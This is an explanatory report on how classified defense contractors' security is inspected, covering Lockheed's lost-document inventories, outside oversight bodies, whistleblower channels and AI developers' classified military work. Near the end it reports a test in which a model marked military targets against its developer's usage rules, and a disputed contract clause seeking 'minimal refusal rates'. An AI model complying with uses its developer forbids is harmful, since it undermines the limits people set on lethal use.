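Lockheed doubted the quality of its July 1986 inventory and started again in August. By March 1987 its staff had found 58,643 Secret and Top Secret documents and 4,343 discrepancies, about three times the 1,460 discrepancies in the first inventory. The new total probably includes many of those 1,460, because GAO drew cases from both inventories when it examined the investigations.

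Lockheed finished these investigations in July 1987 and considered 586 documents unresolved. It counted another 1,461 as resolved because the people responsible believed they had accidentally destroyed them. The resident government representative did not accept this, or Lockheed's explanations for 145 others, and put the unresolved total at 2,192. He told Lockheed to keep these cases open for four years in case any documents turned up. After that, the company would remove those still missing from its records.

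Northrop's figures look better by either standard:

| | Lockheed, July 1987 | Northrop, December 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret and Top Secret documents | 58,643 | About 260,000 |
| Items investigated | 4,343 (7.4%) | 1,822 (0.7%) |
| Unaccounted for, by the company's count | 586 (1.0%) | 780 (0.3%) |
| Unaccounted for or without proper records | 2,192 (3.7%) | 1,164 (0.4%) |

Lockheed's rate was about eight times Northrop's by the stricter count in the last row. The true gap may be smaller, because Lockheed had searched the whole plant while Northrop's figures came from routine checks.

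The early results at Lockheed were misleadingly good. In July 1986, about 5 percent of the completed investigations were unresolved. The final share was 13 percent by Lockheed's count and 50 percent by the representative's. The company had probably solved the easy cases first. The headlines about a thousand lost secrets went beyond the evidence at the time, but the representative's final total was higher than the figure in any of them.

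Lockheed had also improved its security. It hired a new security director who reported to a vice president, cut the number of substations from 53 to 23, computerized its records and required employees to complete security training before renewing their badges. The Air Force formally inspected Lockheed four times between June 1986 and June 1987, so a sponsoring service could evidently inspect its own carve-out often enough when it wanted to. But Lockheed was also under pressure from Congress and from the withheld payments, so the Air Force's inspections were not the only reason it improved.

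GAO then tested 235 document numbers from three sets of records. For the 158 from the master records, it found every document or a record of what had happened to it, although one destruction form lacked signatures. It found four clerical or administrative errors among the 47 from the substations. It could not account for two of the other 30, which came from cases Lockheed had investigated and closed as solved. This last sample is small, but it is worrying that the worst result came from documents Lockheed had investigated individually.

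GAO also found faults in 33 of the 149 investigation reports it read. One investigator was supposed to find copy 19 of a document, but the report instead listed copy 20 as both destroyed by Lockheed and sent by Lockheed to another contractor. The representative told GAO that he had seen similar mistakes and had sent the reports back for correction.

### Warning signs

An inspector could have recognized the trouble at Burbank from the paperwork. The table pairs faults GAO found there in 1986 with simple checks inferred from those faults.

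| Warning sign | What GAO found at Lockheed | A simple check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inventories | Lockheed could not provide reports for the previous 18 months. | Ask for the latest reports and recount part of one. |
| Outdated custodians | Documents remained charged to employees who had moved or retired. | Compare the names in the records with a current staff list. |
| Unsupported destruction records | Employees certified destruction a year or two late, or signed before destroying anything. | Compare the dates, and look for signed forms for documents still on the shelf. |
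| Unregistered documents | Some classified documents had never entered the control system. | Pick documents from the shelf and look for their records. |
| Unreported losses | Substations could not find items but did not report them missing. | Trace a missing document through the company's reports. |
| Weak investigations | One report stated that an employee had destroyed an item on a certain day, when he had only said that he might have put it in a burn box. | Read the evidence behind several closed cases. |
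| Too few staff | Lockheed cut resources for document control as the program grew. | Compare the number of clerks with the number of documents over several years. |

The false destruction records were the most serious of these. If an inventory is skipped, the next inspector can still discover that a document is missing. But if an employee certifies that he burned a blueprint that is actually in someone's garage, every later inventory will treat it as destroyed. Dingell called the late records forgeries. GAO's account suggests that some may have been more innocent, since some of the employees thought they had destroyed the documents by accident. But others could not remember destroying them at all, so they could not honestly certify that they had.

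Unregistered documents are also easy to miss, because most inventories start from a list. An inspector who picks a hundred entries from the records and finds all hundred documents has learned nothing about papers that were never listed. Checking the documents on the shelves against the list can find unregistered papers that are still in the plant. If someone has already taken an unregistered document away, neither check will detect the loss.

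A short list of reported losses can also mean that a contractor is not reporting them. Before 1986 an inspector might have preferred Lockheed's records to Northrop's, because Northrop was opening hundreds of investigations a year while some Lockheed substations did not report missing documents. A plant that holds tens of thousands of documents and reports no losses warrants closer inspection.

Lockheed's employees noticed the problems before Congress did, so an inspector should also talk privately with the document clerks. Besides Dingell's allegations about the two employees who reported the problems, the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations accused Lockheed in 1987 of firing internal auditors who gave managers bad news. A clerk who has heard such stories is unlikely to mention a missing blueprint in front of the company's security director.

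## Checking the inspectors from outside the program

In 1986 Lockheed employees, a House subcommittee and GAO had to step in over missing inventories that the Air Force's representative had noticed months earlier. If a component's inspectors fail today, several offices outside the program could find out: the Pentagon's special access central office and oversight committee, the Inspector General, contract auditors, the Information Security Oversight Office, GAO and Congress. None of them is required to make regular security visits to carved-out contractors, and most need the Pentagon's permission to see a program.

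### The central office and the oversight committee

The Pentagon's special access central office (DoD SAPCO) is the closest outside check on the inspectors. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 directive, its director is a general, an admiral or a senior civilian who reports directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, so the office is independent of the military departments. Lack of access rarely hinders the office, because the director can approve access to any of the department's programs unless the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has withheld that power.

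The central office learns of security problems mainly from the components' reports, and the director notifies the Deputy Secretary and the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security of significant incidents. But an inspector can't report a fault he or she overlooks. To catch such omissions, the office would have to look for an unlikely absence of problems, such as no bad ratings in five years at a component with dozens of contractors.

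Each program also has an oversight authority, either the director of the central office or one of four under secretaries. This official is the main check on a program's purpose, must keep the work within its approved scope, and reviews every year whether the program still needs special access protection. Under the Department of Defense's 2024 instruction, however, the same under secretary can both manage and oversee a program. That under secretary must then coordinate with the other oversight authorities, who may be reluctant to press a colleague who also reviews their programs.

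Intelligence work gets another check from the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense for Privacy, Civil Liberties, and Transparency, who ensures that officials carry out the audits required by the department's intelligence oversight rules. But this official relies on the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security to act as his or her special access central office, and that under secretary also oversees special access programs.

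The Special Access Program Oversight Committee, chaired by the Deputy Secretary, sits above them all. Eight of its 20 members come from the military services. The department's General Counsel, budget chief and head of cost analysis are also members, but the Inspector General is not. Each year the committee reviews whether programs still need protection, whether commanders and allies should learn of them, and whether waived programs should stay waived. The quality of contractor inspections is not a listed topic, although members could raise it with the Deputy Secretary, who may have approved the carve-out.

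### What the Inspector General can see and compel

The Defense Department's Inspector General can audit or investigate almost anything in the department. The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* bars members of the armed forces from the job and lets the Inspector General start any audit or investigation he or she considers appropriate.

Many of the Inspector General's projects begin without a complaint. DoD Office of Inspector General's *Fiscal Year 2026 Oversight Plan* (2025) describes an annual planning process, as well as work prompted during the year by new laws, hotline complaints and requests. In March 2026, for example, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) began an audit of access to the department's cloud computing by contractors in "countries of concern" because Congress had required it in the annual defense bill.

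A request from Democratic lawmakers led to another audit that November. RedState's *The Pentagon Has Flunked Nine Straight Audits* (2026) reports that the audit covers how the department awards contracts, loans and investments in several industries, including "super intelligence", a term from the Inspector General's memo. The auditors will check the controls against improper influence and the safeguards for nonpublic information. The audit is about how officials choose companies, not how inspectors examine a contractor's special access rooms.

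To examine those rooms, the Inspector General's staff need access to the program. The 2024 instruction treats their office as another component of the Defense Department, and its table of approving officials has no separate entry for them. For the more restricted group of programs, the approving official is the director of a special access central office or the program's manager. An evaluator could therefore have to ask the manager of the program under review for permission. If that manager refused, the evaluator could go to the director of DoD SAPCO.

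The Inspector General can subpoena witnesses after giving the Attorney General seven days' notice, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. This power does not extend to federal employees, whose testimony the Inspector General must get by other means. In the invented contract with Larkfield Systems, the Inspector General could subpoena the company's security officer but not the Air Force official who inspected the company. The Inspector General makes recommendations in its reports, and the department decides how to respond.

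### How the Secretary can stop an investigation

Federal agency heads generally may not stop an inspector general's audit. The Secretary of Defense may, if the work requires access to information about any of five subjects:

- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence matters
- counterintelligence matters
- criminal investigations by other Defense Department offices that relate to national security
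- other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security.

The list does not mention special access programs, but the last item is broad enough to cover most of them. The Inspector General works under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control" on the listed subjects. If the Secretary determines that it is necessary to preserve national security interests, the Secretary can prevent an audit from starting, halt one under way, deny access to the information or block a subpoena.

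If the Secretary blocks an evaluation, the Inspector General must send a statement within 30 days to the Armed Services Committees, the Senate's homeland security committee, the House's oversight committee and any other appropriate committees. The Secretary then has another 30 days to send them the reasons. If the Secretary blocked an evaluation of Larkfield's inspectors on March 1, the statement would be due by March 31. If it arrived that day, the reasons would be due by April 30.

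The law gives Congress no vote on the decision, so lawmakers who objected would have to use their ordinary powers, such as hearings and budgets. Two of the four named committees are not defense committees, and their members have no automatic access to special access programs, so the Inspector General might have to describe the blocked work to them in very general terms.

The duty to notify Congress probably discourages formal prohibitions, but it is less useful against delay. If a program manager took six months to approve an evaluator's access, it would be hard to show that the Secretary had exercised any power, and the 30-day notification period might never start.

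The Secretary's authority does not stop the office from criticizing him. In *Pete Hegseth IG Report on Signal Scandal* (2025), the DoD Office of Inspector General warned that using a personal phone to send nonpublic information through Signal, a commercial messaging app, could compromise sensitive information. The report is good evidence of the office's independence, but a secretary could more easily justify blocking an inquiry into an unacknowledged aircraft than one into his own phone use.

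### The 2019 evaluation of carved-out programs

The DoD Office of Inspector General has evaluated the inspection of carved-out contractors at least once. Its *Evaluation of Special Access Programs Industrial Security Program* (DODIG-2019-054, 2019) assessed whether components' inspections were effectively protecting contractors' facilities, information and technology, concentrating on carved-out programs. Nobody had covered the subject in the previous five years.

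The evaluation ran from October 2017 through December 2018. The team visited DoD SAPCO, the Air Force Office of Special Investigations and DCSA (then the Defense Security Service), followed by several contractors, including a medium-sized company under foreign ownership. The report's list of government offices includes no Army or Navy inspection office, although the team may have learned about those offices' work at the contractors' sites.

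At each contractor, the evaluators used the November 14, 2017 version of the template that components' own inspectors had to use. They covered the six core areas and checked contracting matters, such as whether a subcontractor had the required facility clearance. They read self-inspections, appointment letters, training records, alarm records and agreements on shared rooms. They skipped the Pentagon's special emphasis items for lack of time.

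This was a sensible way to test an inspector. If the evaluators found a fault that the last inspection should have caught, they had evidence about the inspection as well as the contractor. But they did not choose the sites at random, so readers can't use the report to calculate what share of carved-out contractors were poorly inspected.

The findings are secret. John Greenewald, who runs an online archive of government documents called the Black Vault, requested the report in April 2019 and received a heavily redacted version that August. The Inspector General's office withheld the findings, the names of the contractors and the number of visits because it said their release could seriously damage national security. The redactions are not evidence that the findings were bad, since a favorable report would also have described how particular companies guard particular programs.

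The office's known later work on special access programs covers auditors rather than security inspectors. DoD Office of Inspector General's *External Peer Review of Air Force Audit Agency Special Access Program Projects* (2024) reports on a review of the Air Force's internal auditors. DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) announces another such review, beginning in April 2026. These peer reviews recur because the Inspector General Act requires them, but no similar rule seems to require another evaluation of carve-outs.

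A later evaluation could exist that the public cannot read. In February 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) listed a classified report on intelligence sharing, with no redacted version. But it published the report's title, as it had done with the evaluation of carve-outs, and no known title since 2019 covers the same subject. The subject also does not seem to be a priority. ExecutiveGov's *DOW IG Names Top Seven Challenges for FY 2027* lists fraud, financial audits and holding contractors accountable among the Inspector General's main concerns for the coming year, but not the protection of classified programs.

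The 2019 evaluation also describes an older system, in which carve-outs were exceptions. A new evaluation of randomly sampled sites would be most useful before July 2029, while evaluators can still compare contractors that DCSA inspects with those that the components inspect.

### Auditors and weapons testers

The Defense Contract Audit Agency has the most regular reason to examine special access contracts, because contractors keep submitting costs. DoD SAPCO arranges the limited access the agency's auditors need. Federal law also lets the agency's director subpoena a contractor's records.

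Auditors look for improper charges, but they may also find signs of other problems. If Larkfield charged the Air Force for four document clerks and employed only one, the auditor would find a false bill, and an inspector would want to check whether the hard drives were still being counted. An invoice for equipment unrelated to analyzing radar tests could mean that the work has gone beyond its approved purpose. But an auditor who has not had a detailed briefing on the program might not recognize either sign.

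The Inspector General monitors whether these auditors follow their own standards and can investigate fraud they uncover. Under federal law, the Inspector General also lists contract audits with significant findings in an annex to a semiannual report to Congress. If the public version leaves out exempt information, the congressional committees must get the full annex within seven days.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work. Under the 2024 directive, this official chooses which special access programs to oversee. According to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30 in May 2025. Staffing was back up to 45 positions that September. The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025. Some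 of the programs it dropped had finished testing or been canceled, and it is unclear how many were special access programs.

### The Information Security Oversight Office and GAO

The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, is the first of these checks outside the Defense Department. Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, gives the office's director a right of access to special access programs. An agency head may limit this access to the director and one other employee of the office or, for extremely sensitive programs, to the director alone.

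Two people cannot inspect many contractors, so the office is better placed to notice that agencies' rules conflict, or that officials are using secrecy for a forbidden purpose, such as hiding a violation of the law. It can review agencies and contractors on site and report what it finds, but it depends on agency heads or the White House to order changes. Its main contact at the Pentagon on special access program policy is the Under Secretary for Intelligence and Security.

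GAO works for Congress and usually starts a review because a law requires it or a committee requests it. Under the 2024 instruction, Pentagon officials may give GAO's staff access to special access programs for specific projects. The director of DoD SAPCO must first consult the chairman and ranking member of the defense committees, unless a law has already given GAO the task. GAO can sue for records that an agency withholds, but not for records about activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

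GAO's job will get harder when DCSA's role ends. GAO can now learn something about the inspection of special access work by reviewing DCSA, as it reviewed DCSA's ordinary inspections in 2026. From August 2029, GAO would have to examine each component's inspectors and would need access to some of their programs.

The public may hear less of what GAO finds, even about weapons that are not secret. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) reports that defense officials blocked the release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter, for the first time in more than 20 years, by labeling it controlled unclassified information. A congressional committee can still act on a report the public cannot see, but it will be under less pressure to do so.

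### What Congress learns about special access programs

Congress can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and refuse to fund a program, so it has more power than any other outside check. Under the 2024 instruction, members of the defense committees can see every special access program within their committee's jurisdiction except waived ones, while members of the intelligence committees can see only programs that the Pentagon has designated as intelligence or intelligence-related. Each committee may have one professional staff member from each party with access to all the non-waived programs it oversees. Members' personal staff get no access.

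Other lawmakers may request access from the director of DoD SAPCO, who consults the chair and ranking member of the defense committees in their chamber. If either objects, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides. The subcommittee that exposed the problems at Lockheed belonged to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, so its members would have had to request access this way under the present rules.

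The main law on reporting is section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code. It describes two annual reports to the defense committees:

- By February 1, the Secretary explains why each new program needs special access protection, estimates its cost and identifies similar programs.
- By March 1, the Secretary gives the total budget request for special access programs and, for each one, a brief description, its milestones, its past costs and its expected costs over the next several years.

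Neither report has to mention inspections, so a committee member could read both every year and learn what a program costs but not whether anyone had inspected its contractors.

These reports may no longer be mandatory. According to a note to section 119, another law ended both annual requirements on December 31, 2021, although the text remains in the Code. The 2024 instruction still directs officials to help report on the state of special access programs "in accordance with congressional reporting requirements", so the Pentagon may have continued to send something similar.

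Other duties in section 119 remain in force. The Pentagon must normally give 14 days' notice before it changes a program's classification or makes classified information about it public. It must also promptly tell the defense committees if it changes its criteria for special access programs. Most importantly, it may not start a program until 30 days after the committees receive notice of it.

On this last point, the Pentagon's 2024 instruction is narrower, mentioning the 30-day wait only for a new "umbrella", a top-level group of related programs. But the instruction also defines every compartment within an umbrella as an individual special access program, so the statute would seem to require a wait for new compartments too. The Pentagon does notify the committees when it changes what these programs protect, which may be how it meets the requirement.

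The Secretary may waive the requirement to include certain information in a report, case by case, if he decides that including it would harm national security. He must then give the information and his justification to the chairman and ranking minority member of each defense committee. Section 119 defines these as four committees and two subcommittees, so at most 12 lawmakers would receive it. The 2024 instruction also allows access for the committees' staff directors and one security manager per committee, and includes the intelligence committees for programs in their jurisdiction. The Secretary cannot waive the 30-day notice, so even a waived program should not begin without it.

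Since 2021, the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* has also forbidden the Secretary of Defense to limit the defense committees' access to any classified program within their jurisdiction, specifically including special access programs. This is hard to reconcile with telling only a committee's leaders about a waived program. The Pentagon could argue that the leaders' access counts as the committee's, though a member it had turned away could argue that the law requires access for every member.

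### How a contractor's employee can report wrongdoing

Suppose an engineer at Larkfield discovers that the Air Force's inspectors recorded a visit to room 210 that never took place. She also suspects that someone is using the test data for a project outside the program's approved purpose.

Under the Department of Defense's 2025 manual, a person who wants to report concerns about an inspection by program security officers must use the special reporting channel listed on the notice in the program's work area. The security director who provides that channel also directs those officers, and the manual does not require the channel to lead to an inspector general. The person would be wise to ask for an investigator from the Defense Department's Inspector General who has access to the program.

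Larkfield's engineer would take a greater risk by going to Congress. Under the 2024 directive, no contractor employee may give special access material to members of Congress or their staff without approval from the director of DoD SAPCO. The rule covers material, so it does not obviously stop her from telling a defense committee, in unclassified terms, that she has a complaint. But if the program is unacknowledged, even saying that might reveal that it exists. She also cannot use the U.S. Code procedure for taking an "urgent concern" meant for Congress to the Inspector General, because it covers only employees and contractors of four defense intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, and her company works for the Air Force.

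The Inspector General must normally keep a complainant's identity confidential, unless disclosure is unavoidable during the investigation. But that rule, like the accompanying ban on reprisals, refers to "employees" and mainly protects people who work for the government.

Under 10 U.S.C. 4701, a defense contractor or subcontractor may not fire, demote or otherwise punish an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is a violation of law, gross mismanagement or gross waste on a defense contract. The law protects reports to an inspector general, GAO, Congress, the officials who oversee the contract and the company managers responsible for investigating misconduct, among others. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Inspector General, and the department can order the company to reinstate her with back pay. The law has an exception for contractors of intelligence agencies,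 and it gives employees no right to show classified information to someone without access to it.

The Larkfield engineer's special access is harder to protect than her job. Government officials decide who has access, and without it she may have no work left to do at Larkfield. The law on contractors' reprisals is aimed at employers, so it may not help her if the Air Force made the decision.

Another rule in the 2025 manual could discourage her. It requires people to tell the component's central office and DoD SAPCO about administrative investigations that may involve a special access program. Read literally, the rule covers an Inspector General's investigation of the central office's own inspectors, so the office could learn of the inquiry before the evaluators arrived. The manual would be better with an exception for such cases.

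### Which checks could notice a problem without a tip

| Check | Safeguards | Money | Legality or purpose | Could it notice a problem without a tip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD SAPCO | Incident reports and trends | Little | Scope of the programs its director oversees | Perhaps, from gaps in components' reports |
| Under secretaries with oversight authority | Whether a program still needs protection | Duplicate programs | Whether work stays within its approved scope | Sometimes, but program staff supply much of the information |
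| Oversight committee | Whether a program still needs protection | Some, through its budget and cost officials | Some, through the General Counsel | Unlikely |
| Inspector General | Occasional evaluations | Fraud and waste | Investigations of misconduct | Yes, if the office chooses to visit |
| Contract auditors | Only by accident | Contractors' costs and bills | Only if a charge looks out of place | Yes, for money |
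| Information Security Oversight Office | Security rules | None | Whether officials misuse classification | Occasionally |
| GAO | When a project covers it | When a project covers it | When a project covers it | Yes, after it has a project and access |
| Congress | Rarely | Budgets and cost growth | A program's stated purpose | Yes for rising costs, rarely for poor inspections |

Billing problems are the easiest to notice, because every contract produces bills and someone outside the program must regularly check them. Weak inspections are harder to notice because they leave the same satisfactory rating in the files as good ones. To tell them apart, someone has to inspect the room again. The Inspector General's team did this in 2017 and 2018, and GAO did something similar at Lockheed and Northrop in the 1980s. A contractor could easily go a decade without such a visit.

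Work outside a program's approved purpose is probably even harder to detect. The oversight authority reviews the program every year, but the 2024 rules do not require anyone from that office to visit the contractor and compare the work with the approved plan. Someone like the engineer in room 210 is most likely to notice, because she can see both what the contract requires and what her colleagues are doing.

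## What classified work AI developers do and who inspects it

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with four developers of advanced AI models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO 2025). By late 2026 Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreements to run their models on classified military networks, and the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work off Anthropic's model, Claude, after a dispute over how the military could use it. There is no public evidence that any AI developer works under a carve-out, although OpenAI has advertised for someone to run security for its special access programs.

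### From prototypes to classified networks

Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon did not have to spend that much. Poulson found in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million under OpenAI's contract.

The contracts became public, with heavy redactions, after a freedom of information lawsuit. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and in return they would explain what their models could do and forecast the risks. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, in classified and unclassified settings.

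Defense and intelligence agencies were using Anthropic's Claude by 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other companies' platforms, including the Maven Smart System, a targeting system run by the data company Palantir.

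The other developers reached classified networks in 2026. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) counted eight in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, adding Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now owns xAI, which makes the model Grok.

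Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft have long served the military in classified settings, while Nvidia and Reflection were new to that work. Reflection had not yet released a model to the public when Warren wrote her letter. ChatGPT and Grok were in use on Maven by September, when Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, compared them with Claude for reporters. He said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

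The Pentagon may still use Claude for some work. When an interviewer asked Michael in November whether it still used Claude at all, he ruled out only "war activities", supply chain work and the uses that Anthropic refuses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The court order also cites spring news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws.

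### The dispute over permitted uses

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what the work was for, not how well the company kept secrets. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and in March Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk.

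Michael argued that Anthropic wanted an approval role in military operations. As evidence, he said that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them for an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic had no technical way to block an operation, though it is reasonable not to want a commander to have to phone a vendor during a battle. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy was purely contractual and that the company could neither see the military's prompts nor change or shut down a model once it was in use.

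Two courts reached different results because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In August the California court struck down one designation as retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

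OpenAI says it has stronger safeguards for similar limits. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't* (2026) describes terms that bar using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions. Under those terms, OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety software and keeps cleared employees involved. If this works as OpenAI describes, the company could notice a forbidden use that Anthropic could not have seen.

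The Intercept found a section on "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February 27 contract amendment, but the government had redacted all of it, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI's staff may stop a use or report it to anyone outside the program. The wording of the contract is also in dispute. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause in the released files calling for "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the clause came from a draft and that it rejected the language.

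A model may also comply with a request that the contract prohibits. In October Anthropic announced rules against using Claude to build targeting software. When the testing firm Vals AI later showed models computer-generated battlefield scenes and simply asked them to mark military targets, Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one in 71 percent of its responses, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and said it was building more safeguards.

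A security inspection would not normally cover any of this. After 18 months of vetting, DCSA gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the disputed restrictions were in force.

### Who oversees security in three working arrangements

An AI developer can do classified work without having any classified documents in its offices. The table shows how the industrial security rules apply to three common arrangements.

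| Arrangement | Who oversees security | Does the developer need a facility clearance? | What a carve-out changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model runs on a government or cleared cloud network | The official who authorizes the network, and DCSA for a cloud company's building | Only if its staff need classified information | DCSA stops inspecting the cloud company's special access work |
| The developer's staff work in government rooms | The command or agency that controls the room, while DCSA oversees the employer | Yes | Very little, because DCSA does not inspect the government's room |
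| The developer does classified work at its own site | DCSA for ordinary classified work, the accrediting agency for intelligence rooms, and the component or DCSA for special access work | Yes, plus approval to store classified material | DCSA stops inspecting the developer's special access work |

Claude Gov is the best-documented example of a model on a cleared network. Anthropic supplied the finished model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. Cloud companies and the Pentagon tested each new version before approving it, and Anthropic only answered their questions. The network's operator held the secrets, so it had most of the duty to protect them.

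A developer that only delivers an unclassified model might not need a facility clearance. It would need one if its engineers had to read classified prompts to find out why the model keeps making a mistake. OpenAI's arrangement requires clearances from the start because its employees are supposed to stay involved after delivery.

The network may belong to companies the public does not associate with a particular model. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run the cloud company CoreWeave's systems in data centers accredited as SCIFs, the secure rooms used for intelligence material. If a developer's model ran there for a special access program, the carve-out would cover the data center, and the developer's own offices might have no special inspector.

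OpenAI's February 2026 contract amendment also lets it place engineers with military organizations, including the combatant commands, which run operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. The host organization controls the doors, safes and computers. OpenAI still needs a facility clearance to sponsor its employees' personal clearances, and DCSA can check whether the company trains those employees and reports their foreign travel. A program security officer would also oversee any engineer who joined a special access program.

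Only classified work at the developer's own site resembles the Larkfield example, where two kinds of work go on behind separate doors. A developer might choose this arrangement to keep its own specialists and computers nearby while it adapts a model to secret radar data, for example. OpenAI has been preparing for classified work on its premises since at least August 2025, when it advertised for a *Head of Industrial Security* (2025) to oversee the design and accreditation of multiple SCIFs and to handle clearances with DCSA. The job covered San Francisco, Washington and New York. OpenAI also advertised for an *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO* to support classified facilities and federal inspections. The advertisements show what OpenAI planned to build, but not how many rooms it has finished or what its staff do in them.

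### Evidence of special access work and carve-outs

The strongest public evidence of special access work at an AI developer is another job advertisement, OpenAI's undated posting for a *Senior Special Programs Security Manager (CSSO/CPSO)*. OpenAI wrote that the manager would lead security for "OpenAI's" special access programs and its work with compartmented intelligence. The duties include accrediting special access facilities, applying DD Forms 254, and leading self-inspections and customer assessments. The manager must also know DoDM 5205.07, the Pentagon's special access security manual.

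Taken literally, the advertisement means that OpenAI already has special access programs. It could also describe work that the company expects, since the new manager would help build the security function. Companies often hire security staff before they win the contracts that need them, because they would struggle to start work without them. OpenAI probably either has special access work or is seriously seeking it, but the advertisement does not identify a sponsor or a contract.

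It is even weaker evidence of a carve-out, because DCSA may still inspect some special access contracts until July 2029, and "customer assessments" could mean visits by almost any government office.

The classified-network agreements also do not show whether a particular contract gives a developer access to a special access program, or who inspects the work. They cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, security categories for cloud systems that specify how well a network must protect its contents. Level 6 is for information up to Secret, and Level 7 is for more sensitive classified work.

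Carved-out AI work could exist without leaving a public trace for several reasons. The government would not list an unacknowledged program under its real purpose. Even for an acknowledged program, the contract form that names the inspectors is controlled unclassified information. The developer may also be a subcontractor, as Anthropic was on some Pentagon systems, and searching prime contracts for its name would then miss the work.

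Ordinary contracts can also go unnoticed. Poulson reported that almost nobody had discussed OpenAI's $3.5 million contract with U.S. Cyber Command, although anyone with an account could find it in a federal database. Federal databases also contained two fake OpenAI subcontracts that a security researcher had inserted to demonstrate a flaw. A record in these databases therefore does not always prove that a contract exists, and a missing record is very weak evidence that there is none.

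Senator Warren wrote that, despite earlier requests, the Pentagon had disclosed only that the May agreements allow "lawful operational use". She asked for the full terms of all eight agreements. Lawmakers on the defense committees may know more, but they could not discuss a classified program in public.

### Whether civilian checks on AI reach classified work

Outside auditors, state officials and federal testers are starting to examine AI developers. Their main obstacle to examining special access work is getting access to it. Even an auditor with full authority over OpenAI could not enter a special access room until officials approved him by name.

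The auditors promised under the White House accord of September 2026 have the weakest claim to inspect classified work. The accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have until December 31 to hire outside auditors, a month before the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due. The list omits Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection, which are four of the eight companies with classified-network agreements. Even a willing company also cannot give its auditor access to the government's secrets.

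State laws leave room for secrecy. California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's lawful activity. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect national security, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a military user caused a disaster with a model in a lawful operation, the developer might not have to report it, or even know about it. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could not say whether the military had used his company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren.

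Developers that use the redaction rule must explain their redactions as far as secrecy allows and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator with the right clearance could later compare the two versions. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. But a state cannot grant access to federal secrets, so the auditors would need the Pentagon's permission to see a special access room.

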